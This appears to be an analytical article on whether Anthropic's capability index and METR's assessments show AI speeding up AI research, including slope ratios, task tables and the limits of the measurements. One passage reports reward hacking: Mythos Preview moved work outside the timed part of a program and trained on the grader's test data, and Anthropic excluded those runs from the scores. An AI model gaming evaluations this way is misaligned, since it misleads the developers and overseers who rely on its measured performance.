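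Figures that Anthropic published with its next model, Opus 4.7, help explain this wide range. The company's eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 followed a line that rose by 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line. If the model at the break is exactly on the old line, the slope from there to Mythos Preview, divided by the old slope, is

1 + 5.8 / (13.6 × T)

where T is the number of years between the two models. Opus 4.6 came out two months before Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.5 about four and a half months before. The table also gives the ratio for a break a year earlier, and for scores three points lower or higher.

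| Time from break to Mythos Preview | 2.8 points above the line | 5.8 points above | 8.8 points above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (Opus 4.6) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| 4.5 months (Opus 4.5) | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The middle column gives 3.6 for a break at Opus 4.6 and 2.1 for a break at Opus 4.5, fairly close to the two ends of Anthropic's range. The match isn't exact because the earlier models weren't all on the trend line. Every row of that column puts the model the same distance above the old trend, and only the length of time changes. A ratio of 4.3 therefore describes the gap between two releases, not a lasting fourfold increase in Anthropic's rate of progress.

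All three breaks depend on the same last point, Mythos Preview, and disappear without it, so they aren't three separate tests either. Ho and colleagues had found that a similar two-line method often produced false alarms, even in simulations with many more models.

Anthropic tested how robust the result was. It removed groups of benchmarks and models, and it refitted the index as it would have stood at each past release to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it was new. The second check helps because the newest model usually has the fewest informative scores. The bend remained, but Anthropic reported that its size varied significantly with the data and the method.

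### What could have caused the jump

The raw results also suggest that Mythos Preview was an unusually large step. The table gives results for six automated research tasks from the system card. The two intervals between models are similar, at just over two months and two months.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel optimisation, best speed-up | 252× | 190× | 399× |
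| Language-model training, average speed-up | 17× | 34× | 52× |
| Time series forecasting, error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 |
| Four-legged robot control, highest score | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Compiler writing, complex tests passed | 69% | 66% | 77% |
| Internal research suite | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.650 |

Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor on three of the six tasks, while Mythos Preview did better than both on all six. However, Opus 4.6 reached 427× on the kernel task with experimental supporting software, more than Mythos Preview reached with the standard software.

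Training towards benchmarks probably can't explain the whole jump. Outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers noted that this problem was unusually easy to verify, so Anthropic's training may still favour tasks of that kind. Mythos Preview also cheated on the tasks in the table in two new ways. In one, it moved the work outside the timed part of the program, and in the other, it trained a forecasting model on the grader's test data. Anthropic excluded those runs from the scores.

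The choice of benchmarks may account for some of the jump. Companies tend to track the skills they are trying to improve, and Mythos Preview's gains in cybersecurity were especially large. It scored 83% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, against 67% for Opus 4.6. If Mythos Preview's gains were concentrated in a few such fields, a loading break would appear in the AECI as a jump in general capability.

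Whether a model appears to be a jump also depends on which models it is compared with. A company that has been behind can rise well above its own trend just by catching up with its competitors. Ramez Naam converted the AECI values to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's and Google's models, and some readers of the chart judged Mythos Preview to be on trend. The comparison isn't an independent measurement, because it used Anthropic's own scores for its models.

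Model size is another plausible cause of the jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of forum posts, treats Mythos as a new and larger model family above Opus. A larger model could exceed the Opus trend even if research was advancing at the same pace. Opus 4.7 supports this explanation because it was only 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the error bars. If a better training method had caused the whole jump, Opus 4.7 would probably have gained more from it, unless Anthropic trained it with unusually little computing power.

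Anthropic credits human research for the jump. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said the AI models available at the time had not helped much. The company calls these accounts its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it is least able to publish. A research advance and a larger model could easily both have contributed.

### Distinguishing a step from a faster pace

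Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio, because Anthropic counts only models that set a new record. Neither did Opus 4.8 in May, which Anthropic (2026) said did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. At 13.6 points a year, the old trend would have taken about five months to reach Mythos Preview's level, so any number of models on that trend could have been released before September 2026 without changing the ratio. Because the ratio can fall only when a model sets a new record, it responds slowly if a jump turns out to be a one-off.

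Results from later models can distinguish a one-time jump from a jump followed by faster growth. After a one-time jump, the index would have stayed 5.8 points above the old trend line. If the growth rate had also doubled in April, the index would have been about 12.6 points above that line by October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the public models alone were consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no change in growth rate, but that the newer internal models ruled this out. He reports that including the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model, to about 1.9.

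Those internal results became public in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews with its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR.

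The next table shows how the estimate changes with the method and the models included.

| Analysis | AECI growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR, main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, range across alternative choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, a jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, the same jump with the slope changing ten weeks later | 1.69 |

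dprkay's version lets the index both jump and change slope. His results suggest that much of the acceleration remains after allowing for a jump, though he was working from METR's published chart and the error bars are very large. When he fitted only the Opus models, he got a slope of 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. He suspects that the Opus models were catching up by learning from the stronger Mythos models. Different model families from the same company can therefore give different rates of progress over the same months.

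METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when it included all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the combined data may understate the progress.

Analysts who include internal models also need to date all models the same way. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview in internal use on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. At the old rate, AECI would rise 1.6 points in six weeks. Dating new models by first internal use and old ones by public release would make recent progress look too fast.

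Public data also point to a speed-up, but a smaller one. Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Mythos 5.2, set the ECI record of 174, which is 24 points above GPT-5's score from 15 months earlier. That is about 19 points a year, or 1.4 times the rate Epoch AI has measured since September 2024. The comparison is rough because it uses only two models, but it is consistent with METR's figure for all developers and suggests that some of the acceleration in the AECI is specific to Anthropic.

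### When the tasks run out

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's own tests of released models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure". They use time horizons and a modelling method that METR calls MCI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*, METR's update to the plot added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks.

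Longer tasks are necessary because a curve fitted to task results becomes unreliable once a model can do nearly all of them. Suppose the longest tasks take people 30 hours and a model completes 90% of them. Its 50% time horizon then lies beyond the data, and METR can only estimate it by extending the fitted curve. If each doubling of task length lowers the logit of success by 1, the horizon is about 140 hours; if it lowers the logit by 0.6, the horizon is about 380 hours. Raising the success rate to 95% changes these figures to about 230 and 900 hours. A few extra successes near the limit can look like a large jump, whose size depends mostly on how steep the curve is assumed to be. Adding longer tasks reduces the problem, but METR had to estimate how long people would need for them, which makes that part of the scale less certain.

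Models' time horizons continued to grow exponentially, but their results were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are consistent with METR's assessment of Mythos 5.2 before its release (METR, 2026). METR found that the model was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

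Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap when she tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. A record score is therefore weak evidence that a model can replace a researcher, though these results don't show that the index is wrong about its benchmarks.

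### Google DeepMind's steady index

By contrast, Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet". The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

One of Google DeepMind's models, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment, and did not conclude that AI was accelerating research. Its index and Anthropic's use different benchmarks, so comparing their growth rates doesn't show which company is improving faster. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according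 to The News International's "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases". His claim is compatible with a steady trend in the index if AI's help has offset something else, such as research problems becoming harder.

### From a faster index to faster research

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said METR had found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's finding was narrower and concerned scores on well-specified tasks. Lewis's objection that capability has no natural unit also applies to any claim that capability is growing twice as fast. Even a real doubling wouldn't show that AI had caused it, because a company can also speed up by hiring more researchers, spending more on computing or making a lucky discovery.

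Part of Anthropic's argument in April was that only earlier models could have helped build Mythos Preview, so a bend in the capability trend at Mythos Preview doesn't show what that model itself can contribute. Technical staff surveyed by the company estimated, on average, that the new model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argued that this didn't make progress four times as fast, because promising ideas still need large amounts of computing power to test.

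Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress through productivity alone would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold. If the pace of progress rises as a constant power of productivity, a fourfold gain would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast. The estimate depends heavily on how much computing power limits research, which is hard for outsiders to check.

Anthropic relied even more on its experience using Mythos Preview. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its supporting software. Anthropic also followed up early reports that the model had made major research contributions, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people first thought. It concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that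 Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

METR attributed more of the later acceleration to AI than Anthropic had in April. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of it, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It also thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The two views don't necessarily conflict, because METR was looking at a later period, when researchers had stronger models to help them.

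It is still unclear whether AI alone had doubled the pace. If total progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. With the same 80% share, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for total acceleration would put AI's contribution between about 1.24 and 2.6. METR also cautioned that the earlier rate may have been unusually slow and that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

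Readers can't check most of the evidence behind these judgements. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even people who saw this evidence could interpret much of it in several plausible ways. The redactions leave the AECI as the most visible part of METR's case, although METR relied more on other evidence.

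The disagreement over Anthropic's threshold also shows how much can depend on a small difference. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. The private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. With uncertainty this wide, being just above or below two has no practical meaning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.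 It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones.

Measures of research work provide evidence that doesn't depend on a capability index. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that this implied researchers had become more than twice as productive, if the code was as good as before and no wordier. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and AI-written code may well be longer for the same work.

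METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot experiment that avoids this problem. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this difference much easier to attribute to AI than a bend in an index is. However, the pilot compared only two AI models, on one task with a clear measure of success. It didn't measure how fast people would have worked without AI, or how well either model helps them choose which research to do.
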